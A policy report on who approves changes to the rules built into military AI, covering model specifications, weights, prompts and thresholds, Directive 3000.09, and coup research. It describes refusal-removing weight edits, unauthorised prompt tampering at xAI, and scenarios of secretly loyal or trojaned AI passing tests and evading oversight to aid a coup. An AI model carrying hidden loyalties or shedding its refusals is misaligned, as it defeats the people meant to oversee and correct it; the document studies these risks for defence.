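# Who approves changes to the rules and values built into military AI

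## Where a military AI's rules are stored and who can edit them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to fly drones, sort intelligence, propose targets and draft paperwork. What a system will do, refuse or prioritise depends on its embedded rules, which consist of the behaviour it learned in training, its written instructions, its numerical settings and the filters around it. People with the right access can alter all of these after a defence ministry has accepted the system for service. Deployment approval is permission to put a given version into service, while change approval is permission to alter the embedded rules, before or after deployment. A ministry can review deployment carefully and still let anyone with access change the rules.

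In a hypothetical case, a ministry approves 200 armed drones in April to attack armoured vehicles inside a border zone, provided the recognition software is at least 90 per cent confident that it has identified one. In October the drones start attacking lorries, although nobody has issued a new deployment order and the commander's instructions have not changed. The supplier may have retrained the recognition model on new pictures. Someone may have lowered the confidence threshold to 75 per cent, or replaced the list of enemy vehicles that the software uses. Or nobody may have edited anything, and the model may be mistaking lorries for armoured vehicles because its training pictures did not include autumn mud and camouflage nets. An observer at the airfield could not tell which of these had happened.

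An approval that names only the aircraft would give very little information about how it will behave, because the same airframe can already fly under quite different software. The US Air Force is testing a prototype uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, as a companion to crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported that in a planned test on 24 February 2026, one of these jets switched in mid-air from an AI pilot made by the firm Shield AI to one made by Anduril, which also builds the aircraft. According to the magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a government-owned standard separates the software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air from the "mission autonomy" that carries out the task, so suppliers can update the mission autonomy without reopening the flight-safety software. The officer in charge of the programme wants it to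 respond to its operators "every single day".

### The storage places

The entries below describe common arrangements. Contracts and security rules shift them, and the times are rough.

| Where the rule sits | Who can usually edit it | How fast | How visible the edit is | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | The developer's policy staff | Days to write, weeks or more to reach a model | High if the developer publishes the text | Only once training has used it |
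| Training and fine-tuning data | The developer, or a contractor that adapts the model | Days to months | Low; the data are large and mostly private | Yes, in every model trained on them |
| Weights | Anyone with write access to the model's files and the skill to use it | Hours to weeks | Invisible to a reader, though a file comparison shows that something changed | Until someone replaces the files |
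| System prompt | The developer, the integrator or an administrator | Minutes | Plain text, for those with access | Until the next edit |
| Retrieved documents | Unit staff, often whoever runs the shared folder | Minutes | Readable but scattered | As long as the document stays in place |
| Numerical settings | Operators, administrators, sometimes the supplier | Seconds | Easy to read and easy to overlook | Until someone resets them; an update may restore the default |
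| Outside filters | Whoever hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Blocked or blank answers appear or vanish | Only on that host |

A model specification is a document that says how an AI model should behave, and developers use it to train or judge the model. OpenAI's specification gives each instruction an authority level and places a few hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, above a larger set of defaults. OpenAI (2025) published a version dated 27 October 2025, and outsiders can compare dated versions to find the edits. However, the commentator thezvi observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that once all the rules sit inside the chain of authority, whoever holds the platform level, meaning the company, can change the rest.

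Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. According to the University of Oxford, the document's hard constraints include a ban on helping any group seize illegitimate military control. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it, without naming them. A ministry that buys a specialised model therefore cannot assume that the public text describes that model.

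The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it changes the weights. How much it changes the rules has to be tested, and in the one military test at hand, it barely changed how often a model refused. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, gave 34 models 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who chose questions that soldiers would really ask and that a model would probably refuse. An openly available OpenAI model refused 97.0 per cent of them, and a version that the researchers' own firm, EdgeRunner AI, had fine-tuned for military work refused 96.7 per cent.

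A later, direct edit to the weights raised the share of questions the military version answered from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 per cent. Because that drop was so small, a buyer who tested the edited model only for competence could easily miss that most of its refusals had gone. The firm sells military models and argues for removing all refusals, and the figures come from a single model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

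Training data can also contain rules that nobody wrote down. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) relayed intelligence sources' claim that the data used to train it to recognise members included some civil defence workers. If so, whoever assembled that data in effect decided that people who resemble civil defence workers should score higher. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile conflicting accounts of the system, describes people setting the parameters in advance and the machine then producing the names.

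A score has no effect until someone sets the threshold at which it counts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites insiders who said that the army lowered the bar for who counted as a Hamas operative, a claim that rests on press reports. In the invented drone fleet, if the software's confidence figures are accurate, a threshold of 90 allows strikes with up to a one in ten chance of hitting the wrong thing. Lowering it to 75 raises that to one in four. Changing the threshold doesn't alter the model's weights, so an inspector who examined only the model would not find the change.

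A setting that limits a weapon can be stored outside it. In early 2026 Russia was steering strike drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX responded by imposing a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine, reported as 90 kilometres an hour by Meduza (2026) and roughly 75 to 90 by DroneXL (2026). Fixed-wing drones above the limit lost their connection, but terminals registered to Ukrainian brigades could get an exemption. The Institute for the Study of War judged that SpaceX's block on Russian users was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Starlink is a communications service, not an AI, but an AI supplier could likewise limit weapons it had never handled by changing a number.

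The system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any user's request, is probably the easiest place to change a language model's conduct. In May 2025 someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, so that it gave a set answer on a political topic. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change had circumvented its existing review process. The public could see the result because Grok was posting about "white genocide" in South Africa on a social network. Far fewer people can read a chatbot's answers on a closed military network. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that military versions of Grok and ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). No public source shows who can edit the military Grok's prompt.

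Many systems also look up documents while they work and treat what they find as guidance. On GenAI.mil, a great many people can supply these documents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million of the department's personnel could build custom assistants, give them data sources and share them with colleagues for immediate use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports an official's count of 100,000 assistants within about two weeks. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, says the tool is for unclassified work, so these assistants write reports and memos and do not aim weapons. Still, an outdated or doctored guidance note in a shared folder would steer every assistant that draws on it, without anyone changing the underlying model.

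Outside filters check what goes into a model or comes out of it. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, these filters produced blank replies, which made up 12.8 per cent of one commercial model's responses to the veterans' questions. They counted the blanks separately because they considered such filters much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour. A force that moves a model from the supplier's servers to its own may leave the filter behind without anyone deciding to.

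All seven places may also be some distance from the machine that fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that assigns targets to many drones at once increasingly makes the lethal decision, and that a definition of autonomous weapons that covers only the drone leaves that decision out. Editing this software changes how a whole fleet behaves without an update to any aircraft. When the drones do need new software, they can get it quickly. Defense Mirror's *Drones Swarm Gets Software Upgraded in Mid-flight by UAV* carried the makers' account of an extra drone that flew out to a swarm and installed new software in seconds.

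### Ordering, deploying and changing

An order gives a system a task within its existing rules. Approving deployment means accepting a particular version of the system, including its rules, for service. Changing the rules changes how the system will carry out any later order.

In the drone fleet, three different people can hold these powers. The squadron commander orders the drones into the zone but has no access to the threshold. An official at the ministry signed the approval in April and can ground the fleet but cannot deploy it. An engineer at the supplier can neither deploy nor ground the fleet, but she can lower the threshold from 90 to 75. Under the same order from the commander, the drones would then kill people they would have spared in April. The official could still ground the fleet but may never learn that the threshold has changed.

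In practice, different organizations already hold some of these powers. According to Edwards Air Force Base, RTX Collins and Shield AI supply the mission software for the Air Force's two prototype jets, which General Atomics and Anduril build, so the company that delivers an aircraft need not be the one that writes its rules. Formal approval processes, such as the US directive that requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, mainly concern the second power.

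Combining the powers is sometimes sensible because front lines move, and a commander who had to wait a week for the ministry to redraw the permitted zone would be using a dangerously outdated map. But a commander who can redraw the zone to follow the front line can also extend it to include a town, and the approval signed in April doesn't cover either change.

### Rules for people and rules in software

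Commanders have long used rules of engagement to tell their forces when, where and against whom they may use force. If a commander wants to add lorries to the permitted targets, the new rule goes through staff officers and usually a legal adviser before it reaches the crews. Any of these people can ask what it means, object to it, refuse it or leak it, though most of the time they will comply. The change cannot take effect until the people who carry it out have been told about it.

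If a software update gives 200 drones a new threshold, they all apply it in the same way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, says that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has historically been one of the checks on rulers. It also says that today's military AI only follows instructions and leaves the operator to judge whether they are legal.

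Putting the same rules in every system's software has advantages. Frightened or tired soldiers misread their rules, and a unit may keep using last month's version. Software applies a well-chosen limit even at night and under fire. But it applies a bad limit just as consistently, whereas any of two hundred human crews could have refused to follow it.

Human review of each target is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. One source in the Lieber Institute's account of Lavender spent 20 seconds on each target, and for some junior suspects, reviewers reportedly checked only whether the target was male. Such a reviewer sees a name on a screen, but the lowered threshold that put it there is stored elsewhere, and nothing in the task prompts the reviewer to look for it.

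### Open, secret and unauthorised changes

Who knew of a change matters as much as who made it. In an authorised open change, someone with change approval makes the edit and the people who approved the earlier version hear of it. In a civilian example from July 2025, xAI revised Grok's prompt to tell the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed. Because the change was open, critics could dispute the text of the prompt.

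A change to a military AI's rules can be validly signed and still be kept secret, often for good reason. An enemy who learns that drones ignore any target identified with less than 90 per cent confidence will paint his vehicles to keep them below that threshold. It matters who else is kept from knowing. The ministry's approving official can still object to a change that is hidden only from the enemy. If a minister orders the change and hides it from that official too, it becomes a silent change, which takes effect without the knowledge of those who approved the earlier version. The extreme form would be giving the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor.

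An outside intruder may make an unauthorised change, but Grok's history suggests that the source can be someone with legitimate access. The Decoder noted that xAI had blamed an employee for a prompt change in February 2025. After a second incident in May, the company promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its promise of measures to ensure that employees "can’t modify the prompt" in this way again.

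## How coup researchers see a change of rules as a route to power

When someone at xAI rewrote Grok's prompt, the damage was limited to a run of strange posts on a social network. Researchers who study how people seize power worry that the same kind of access could help someone do so in a country whose armed forces have replaced many soldiers with machines. In a Forethought report of April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups need the cooperation of many people and that autonomous forces could remove this need. Control of the country would then depend on whom the machines obey, which is set by a built-in rule that someone with the right access can edit.

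### Why a coup needs so many people

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to take over the state suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office legitimately removes the checks on his power one after another, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups well but executive coups rather less well.

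A small group can carry out a coup if most of the army goes along with it. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains how this happens, drawing on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers rarely want to fire on each other, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side, which they identify by watching everyone else. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them. Or they call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. If nobody does, a tenth of the army can prevail over the rest, even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

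A few people can carry out a coup if thousands of others stand aside, but the plotters can't be sure beforehand that those people will. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, which makes it very hard for a president to get their help with a coup. New rulers also need people to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers took power but eventually handed it back because of discontent across society.

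### When machines take the soldiers' place

According to Forethought, sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people a leader now has to win over, so he would no longer need their support. An AI has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution it serves. Davidson and his co-authors don't think AI will be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect public pressure to make military systems follow the law. But a head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. War, or the threat of it, could also rush these systems into service with inadequate safeguards.

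The automation need not be complete. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of the systems secretly loyal to him, provided that the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Singh's reasoning still applies, except that human soldiers stand aside because of a guess about how their comrades will behave, which may change, while a machine does so because somebody wrote that rule in advance.

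Someone has to decide in advance whom a military AI will obey and build that into its rules, whereas a general learns whom his soldiers will really obey only in a crisis. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that under current law it might be completely legal to program robots that replace American soldiers to follow the commander-in-chief. He said this in passing and hedged it, but if he is right, the loyalty of an automated army is largely a design choice.

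### Where editing the rules comes in

Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to stage a coup, and changes to the rules built into the AI matter more in some than in others.

The simplest route is a flawed command structure, in which the machines give too much weight to one person's orders. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

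That flaw is present from the start, so a careful review before deployment is approved could catch it. But a later edit could produce the same flaw in a force that entered service with the law ranked first. That edit might be a single sentence in a system prompt, telling the machines to presume that the commander-in-chief's orders are lawful. This variant is an inference from the scenario.

A secret loyalty would be harder to find, because the system would appear to serve its institution. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. In its account, a chief executive replaces his staff with AI systems that openly obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next until one controls military equipment. In a scenario set in 2030, the head of a government AI project creates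 secret loyalties because he fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. The military deploys drones and tanks that have passed rigorous security tests, and his combat robots later surround the White House.

Every new generation in this chain involves a change of rules, but the decisive change happens inside the company, perhaps years before a defence ministry sees a product. Defence contractors could also pass the loyalty on unknowingly by using the company's AI to design their own systems. A ministry's power to approve changes would come too late to prevent that, but it could stop an update from adding a loyalty to a system that had arrived without one.

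Forethought distinguishes a secret loyalty from a trojan, which is a planted behaviour that a few rare inputs set off. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, including in situations that nobody had planned for. In April 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system such a loyalty without anyone noticing, but that trojans might well be possible already. For the near future, then, a ministry has more reason to worry about crude edits such as trojans than about secretly loyal systems.

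An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could also seize power by hacking many military systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. An intruder who rewrites the machines' list of commanders has made an unauthorised change of rules. But requiring approval for changes would not stop an intruder who steals a general's password and gives orders in his name, because the rules stay the same. Nor would it stop someone from secretly building a private army in AI-run factories, the last possibility Forethought describes, because that does not depend on an existing force.

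The most direct warning about updates, in a note to Forethought's advice on security inside AI companies, is that updating a widely deployed system by fine-tuning it could remove its guardrails or introduce a secret loyalty. The list of routes to a coup has no separate entry for such updates, although a plotter could use them to corrupt machines that had passed every test.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

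One defence is to build military AI that won't take part in a coup. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for AI agents that obey the law. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a review of the proposal, summarises it as saying that such agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the person they work for.

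The reasoning comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A delivery driver has to stop at red lights even if his employer is in a hurry. If he had no duty of his own to obey the law, the employer could profit from dangerous driving while other people suffered the injuries.

In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Cullen O'Keefe uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that is perfectly loyal to its principal and willing to break the law for them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify, before giving AI agents any government power, that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons refuse illegal orders. It also tentatively suggests a strict rule against these weapons firing on the country's own citizens.

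Suppose a general orders his machines to arrest the members of parliament and they refuse. He could have tried persuasion, promises or threats on human troops, but with machines he needs somebody who can change the rule that makes them refuse. The more reliably the machines refuse, the more someone planning a coup gains by changing the rule before giving the order.

That conclusion is an inference from the two proposals together. FitzGerald and colleagues edited a military model and removed most of its refusals, which gives the conclusion some support. But a refusal to join a coup might be harder to remove than a refusal to answer soldiers' questions.

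A general planning a coup may not have to change the rule that makes military AI refuse illegal orders. A law-following machine depends on people to tell it what is happening and what the law is. Forethought notes that AI systems will by default have less context than people, and that someone could mislead them about recent events or fine-tune them on false claims. A forged emergency decree among the documents the machines consult might have the same effect. A leader with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser could also have it look for a legal loophole that the machines would accept but no human colonel would take seriously.

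Sometimes there is no clear law for machines to follow, as when a court and a president each claim that the other is acting illegally in a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers training machines to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their specification, but this would give the writers far too much power. Machines that deferred completely to a committee of interpreters would allow the committee to stage a coup. If machines interpreted the text themselves, they might act on loopholes that its writers had never noticed. Forethought's firmest advice is to put enormous effort into testing odd cases beforehand. But the tests cover only the version of the specification in use at the time, so a later edit can make their results invalid.

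*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises further doubts about using law as a rule for machines. Many areas of law depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not carry over easily to AI. Some actions that are harmless when a person takes them also become harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale.

A coup could involve both problems. An order to station ten drones at a bridge near parliament may be routine, and three thousand drones could each receive an equally innocent order. Whether this is a crime depends on the general's purpose, which no single drone can observe. The paper suggests that, besides the technical work, the law may need amending. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support the idea, cautiously call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

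### The smallest group that is enough

In a hypothetical force of 10,000 armed drones, 100 officers each command 100 drones, which carry out any order from their own officer. A plotter who needs 3,000 drones to hold the capital has to recruit 30 officers.

He could instead try to get a corrupted version of the software into service. He would need two engineers at the supplier and the four officials who sign the deployment approval. Or he could corrupt the version already in service through an update. If nobody guards the updates, he would need an engineer to write the change, a colleague to sign the file and an administrator to send it out.

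The plotter will choose whichever route needs the fewest people. The routes here need 30, 6 and 3, so the smallest sufficient group is 3 people. The table shows what happens when the ministry adds six more signatories to its deployment approval, requires eight independent signatories for every update, or does both.

| Route | At the start | Stricter deployment approval only | Guarded updates only | Both |
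|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders through officers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Corrupted version that passes deployment approval | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Update to the version in service | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Smallest sufficient group | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Doubling the number of people needed to corrupt the deployment approval would not help, because the plotter would not use that route anyway. Guarding only the updates would help, but the plotter would then use the deployment approval instead. Splitting the drones among 200 officers would raise the first row to 60 and leave the last row unchanged. If the drones followed the law and reliably refused to join a coup, no number of officers would be enough, but three people could still carry out the coup through an update.

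The size of the group matters partly because any recruit might report the plot. If each had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, three recruits would keep the secret about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), eleven about 9 per cent of the time, and 30 about once in 800 attempts. Real plotters choose people they trust and can frighten, so the true differences would be smaller.

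The number of people involved can also overstate how many a plotter must recruit. If one director can order all three people in the update process to cooperate and dismiss anyone who refuses, the number may be closer to one. The eight new signatories help only if they can tell what they are signing. Otherwise, the plotter can deceive them and still need to recruit only the original three.

Even a competent signatory might not recognise some dangerous updates. Suppose someone proposes that in any dispute between branches of government, drones should stay on the ground unless their own officer expressly orders them up. Everyone in the process might approve this in good faith as a sensible precaution. But if Davidson's 10 per cent is right, a plotter would then need only 1,000 active drones, and therefore ten officers instead of 30. Forethought adds in a note that a head of state who couldn't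 seize control of military AI might still be able to stop it from intervening. Change approval would therefore have to cover edits that make weapons do less as well as edits that make them do more.

Buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends so that no single company can subvert the whole force, would also raise the number of people the plotter needs. If four suppliers each updated 2,500 drones through their own three-person process, the plotter would need the people in two of those processes, six in all. If the ministry then sent all four suppliers' updates through a single server that three administrators could tamper with, the number would fall back to three.

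### From shared orders to shared changes

For military AI, Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of weapons should need approval from several people. For companies that develop AI, it recommends having a second person review code and separating duties so that nobody controls the whole of a task. A separate approval process for changes inside a defence ministry would combine these ideas by requiring several people to approve edits to how the machines respond to orders, just as they would approve the orders. This combination is an inference, but Forethought makes a similar suggestion, that larger changes in a force's strategic objectives could require more approvers.

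### Doubts about the argument

Forethought acknowledges that all its risk factors require AI much more capable than that of April 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties also require institutions such as armies to have deployed it. Such AI would surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, which many researchers and industry leaders thought plausible within five or ten years. By comparison, the Air Force's YFQ-44A is a prototype, and the assistants on GenAI.mil are used to write memos.

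The drone example requires less advanced AI than the authors assume, because a large fleet with few commanders and one source of updates needs a good deal of autonomy but no superhuman strategist. Drones can't collect taxes or run hospitals, so a usurper who relied on them would still need civil servants, and could fail as the soldiers in Ghana did. Until machines can do much more of a state's work, a fleet with altered rules might help someone seize power but not keep it. Forethought answers that safeguards have to be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, so the work should start early. That is a good reason to design an approval process for changes now, but a weaker reason to accept a slow or expensive one.

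Armies test what they buy, and Forethought expects them to vet autonomous systems carefully, but it gives several reasons why they might still miss a secret loyalty. If one company were far ahead of the rest, it might be the only organisation with the expertise to examine its own product. Systems inside the company that were already secretly loyal could work hard at passing the tests. And a government that feared for its survival might consider a badly vetted weapon the lesser evil.

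These replies are about systems that are already corrupted when an army buys them. But strict vetting at purchase makes a later edit more attractive to a plotter, much as reliable refusals do. An army that fully retests every update has already dealt with much of this problem, but it still has to decide which edits count as updates, and a change to a threshold or a shared document may not count as one.

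A leader might not have to hide what he was doing, either. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts permit it. An approval procedure might slow such a president down, but he could probably appoint new signatories or abolish it.

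Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Governments can't rewrite their suppliers' terms of service on their own. Removing safeguards is harder to justify when they are well established and impose little burden. Many would-be usurpers would take an easy chance if one came up but would not spend years creating one. Leaders may also want to restrain their successors, and Forethought notes that George Washington and most of the presidents after him voluntarily declined to seek a third term.

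The point about opportunists is probably the most persuasive for change approval. A leader who would never organise a conspiracy of 30 officers might still be tempted to seize power if a phone call to one engineer were enough. The point about suppliers is weaker, because a ministry that buys from several companies, as Forethought advises, can move its work to whichever has the loosest terms.

Requiring approval for changes would also force a determined leader to act in public. If he has to dismiss five signatories before an update can go out, legislators, judges and officers can see him doing it while the machines still follow the old rules. They would have to act before the update goes out, though, and in the scenario of the popular president nobody manages to stop him.

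## What defence policy and weapons law require when a system is changed

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, requires some altered weapons to go back to senior officials for a new decision. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. The press had reported no new text by early December, so the 2023 version still appears to be in force.

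Its safeguards aim to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The cause might be a software fault, an enemy hack or a confusing screen. If someone edits a drone's rules to help seize power, the resulting attack is intended, so the safeguards are not aimed at it. Many of them would still make it harder, but mostly as a side effect.

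### Which weapons need senior review

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the particular group of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on the one tank its crew chose. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches a border zone and attacks whatever tanks it finds there is therefore autonomous, even if a soldier can call it off.

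Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve it. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it.

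These officials must verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it will break off or request instructions if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. Before the weapon is fielded, they check that the force has a way to detect changes in its surroundings, incoming data and use.

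The reviewers must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This is sensible, because a slow fix could keep a fleet grounded for months, but a plotter may be able to corrupt the weapon just as quickly. The reviewers do look at tampering and cybersecurity, but the directive describes these as a matter of "unauthorized parties", which does not include an engineer with a valid login. Their checklist has no item on who will be able to edit the weapon once it is in service.

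Several kinds of weapon need only ordinary procurement approval, not the senior review. These are purely semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force, and operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects, not people, to defend bases or crewed or uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for base defence is easy to justify, because a gun has only seconds to stop a salvo of incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system.

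The commanders who run American operations around the world may not modify an exempt weapon in a way that ends its exemption unless it first passes the senior review. For example, a commander who wanted a base-defence gun to select human targets would need the three signatures.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review. Two people can therefore set aside a review that normally takes four. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and does not require a review afterwards. Its separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

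### When a changed weapon has to go back

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

Whether a change needs a new review therefore depends heavily on the wording of the first approval. If officials approved a drone for use against "ground vehicles", the approval already covers lorries. If they approved it for use against armoured vehicles inside a border zone, as in the hypothetical fleet of 200 drones, adding lorries probably means a new review. The table applies the test to that fleet as though the Pentagon owned it. The answers are interpretations, and a Pentagon lawyer might disagree with some of them.

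| Edit | New senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add lorries to the target list | Probably | The officials approved armoured vehicles only |
| Extend the permitted zone to include a town | Probably | A town is a very different environment from open border country |
| Lower the confidence threshold from 90 to 75 | Unclear | The listed targets stay the same, and people could disagree about whether a setting belongs to the algorithm |
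| Retrain the recognition model on new pictures | Unclear | The model may behave much as before or very differently, and only testing can tell |
| Presume that the commander-in-chief's orders are lawful | Unclear, and easy to miss | Targets, missions and places all stay as they were |

Analysts at CSIS have criticised the policy for leaving retraining undefined. The 2023 text has no rule for how much retraining makes an algorithm substantially different. Its drafters evidently expected retraining to be routine, because the text requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

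One strength of the test is that it compares the modified weapon with the version senior officials approved, rather than with the previous one. If someone lowered a threshold one point at a time, the total change would in principle still trigger a review once it was large enough, but only if somebody kept comparing the weapon with the approved version.

The weakest part of the process is probably that the people who want a change also judge whether it is big enough to need approval. Each armed service has to submit its own weapons for review when they need one. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. A dishonest programme office could therefore decide that a change needs no review without consulting the group.

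### Testing after a change

The duty to retest is broader than the duty to seek a new review. It covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, and it applies to "any further changes" after a weapon's first operational tests, even if they are not substantial. Testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features and look for new ways the weapon can behave.

The directive describes that behaviour as a set of operating states. A drone might have states for waiting, searching, tracking and attacking, and a table called the state transition matrix records how it can move from one to another. If an engineer adds a state, testers have to examine how the drone behaves in it. If she changes the table, for instance by letting the drone go from searching to attacking without tracking first, the whole weapon may need testing again. The Pentagon's director of operational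 test and evaluation decides how much of this testing is done.

This would catch many crude edits. If an update made the hypothetical drones fire at lorries, competent testing on a range with a few lorries would reveal it. But testing would miss a hidden rule about whose orders come first unless the testers happened to stage a dispute between a president and a court. In any other test, the drone would move through the same states in the same order, with every safety feature intact.

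It is unclear how faithfully programmes follow up after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. A ministry can't detect an unannounced change in a system it doesn't monitor. Six of the officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The auditors were also checking the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is weaker than a directive.

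A newer rule comes closer to requiring approval for changes than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it covers only code written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a department-wide software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. If an AI tool writes a change to a function that is critical to safety or security, a human must review and approve it. If a coding assistant proposed removing a drone's geographic limit, an identifiable person would have to approve the edit, whereas an engineer who made the same edit herself would face ordinary code review. Development teams must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to write or test their software.

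### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

Pressure to move faster had been building since January 2026, when the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" fighting force in a strategy memo. It set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and created a body that can waive internal requirements not set by statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the Pentagon used the memo to tell suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and implied that it would reassess its earlier restraints.

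Replacing a model every few months is more of a problem for a weapon than for an assistant that drafts memos, because each new model brings new trained behaviour and realistic field tests take time to arrange. The new body could perhaps waive some of the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, since they are also internal requirements. This is an interpretation of its powers, and it is not known to have waived any.

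President Trump ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without an announcement. Part of the policy may also be secret, because the memorandum promised a classified annex.

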